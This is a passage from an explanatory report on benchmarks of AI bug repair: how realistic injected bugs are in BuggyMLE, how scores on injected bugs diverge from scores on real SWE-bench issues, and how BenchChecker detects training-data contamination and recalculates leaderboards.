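When no matching set of real defects exists, a builder can check whether the injected ones look real. Wu and colleagues did this for *BuggyMLE*. Their expert judged 30 bugs before seeing a language model's ratings and accepted 27 as plausible. But one person judging 30 bugs leaves a lot of room for error, and a bug that looks plausible may still almost never occur in practice.

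Claude Opus 5 rated each bug from 1 (obvious sabotage) to 5 (an ordinary oversight). One bug rated 5 switches a network into training mode only once, before the training loop starts. The first validation check switches the network out of training mode, so it is in the wrong mode for 44 of the 45 rounds of training. Bugs rated 1 include changes justified by an invented fact about the data.

Models repaired the realistic bugs (those rated 4 or 5) less often than the others, and task difficulty doesn't fully explain the difference. In ten-bug repositories that contained both kinds, Claude Sonnet 5 fully removed 12 of the 93 realistic bugs and 29 of the 104 others. All ten models that Wu and colleagues examined bug by bug removed a smaller share of the realistic bugs.

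If real bugs resemble the ones rated 4 or 5, the benchmark's overall score overstates how well models find real bugs. But the rating may partly measure how hard a bug is to find, because a language model gives strange-looking code a low rating and another language model finds such code easily. Ratings from engineers, for bugs of equal measured effect, would better separate realism from difficulty.

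Wu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to repair injected bugs, then tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from GitHub repositories. The full training programme raised the number of issues it resolved from 73 (24.3%) to 99 (33.0%). This is indirect evidence that injected bugs have something in common with real ones, but it doesn't show whether a model's score on injected bugs predicts its score on real ones.

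The partly trained versions are more informative about scores:

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Single injected bugs repaired | Real issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.6% | 24.3% |
| Imitation of successful repairs only | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Imitation and practice, easy tasks only | 50.0% | 17.0% |
| Imitation and practice, hard tasks only | 22.7% | 22.0% |
| Full programme | 72.7% | 33.0% |

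Two versions of the model more than tripled their success on injected bugs but got worse at real issues. Choosing by injected score would therefore have favored them over the untrained model, which was better at real issues. Part of the explanation must be that these versions had trained on this kind of task, while SWE-bench Lite covers general software. Developers who train on injected bugs should therefore expect the injected score to become an unreliable guide to performance on real issues, even when the test repositories are new.

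### Benchmarks of real bugs can mislead too

Using real bugs makes a benchmark more realistic, but the answers are usually public, so models may have seen them in training. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *BuggyMLE*) tested how much this inflates scores on two benchmarks of real bug fixes, SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. Because companies rarely disclose their training data, the method uses only a model's text output and the public history of each repository.

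First, it tests whether the model has trained on the repository. It picks rare words that recur in the repository's code, shows the model the text leading up to each one, and counts how often the model produces the exact word. If a model that hadn't seen the repository would succeed with probability *P*₀, the chance of at least *k* successes in *n* attempts is

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P*₀ⁱ (1 − *P*₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

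If *P*₀ = 0.1, six or more successes in 20 attempts would happen by chance about 1% of the time, so such a result suggests that the model has seen the code. The full method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

Second, it checks whether the bug's fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff. It searches the repository as of that date for code similar to the fix and, if the comparison is inconclusive, runs the benchmark's tests on the code it finds. A bug counts as contaminated if both checks succeed. On three models with known training data, the method scored around 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

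Wu, He and colleagues then removed the contaminated bugs and recalculated the leaderboards as of October 2025. The success rates of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified fell by 5% to 12% of their original values. On tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, they fell by 20% to 29%, but only 21 to 25 of those tasks remained. GPT-5 in one agent program went from 14 of 42 (33%) to five of 21 (24%), and one more success would have halved that drop.

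Filtering also raised the share of one-to-four-hour tasks, from 8% to 14% in the top entry's results, which lowers the overall score even without memorisation. That entry fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, but applying its filtered success rates to the original mix of tasks gives 77.6%, so most of its drop comes from the harder mix. For the best entry that used GPT-4, a 2023 model, the same correction still leaves a large fall, from 22.4% to about 15%. Contamination seems to have affected older models' scores a great deal and those of the strongest 2025 models much less.

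Real bug reports can also contain hints about the solution. Wu, He and colleagues found such hints in the reports for 21 of the 61 uncontaminated bugs that the top ten entries consistently fixed, but in none of the reports for the 25 uncontaminated bugs that those entries consistently failed to fix.

Injecting new bugs doesn't fully prevent models from relying on memory. The right repair for an injected bug is usually the original code, which a model trained on the repository has already seen. When Wu, He and colleagues applied their first test to a code-completion benchmark, models reproduced the exact missing code up to 60% more often if the repository was in their training data. To keep the repair out of training data, the benchmark's builder must also keep the original code private.
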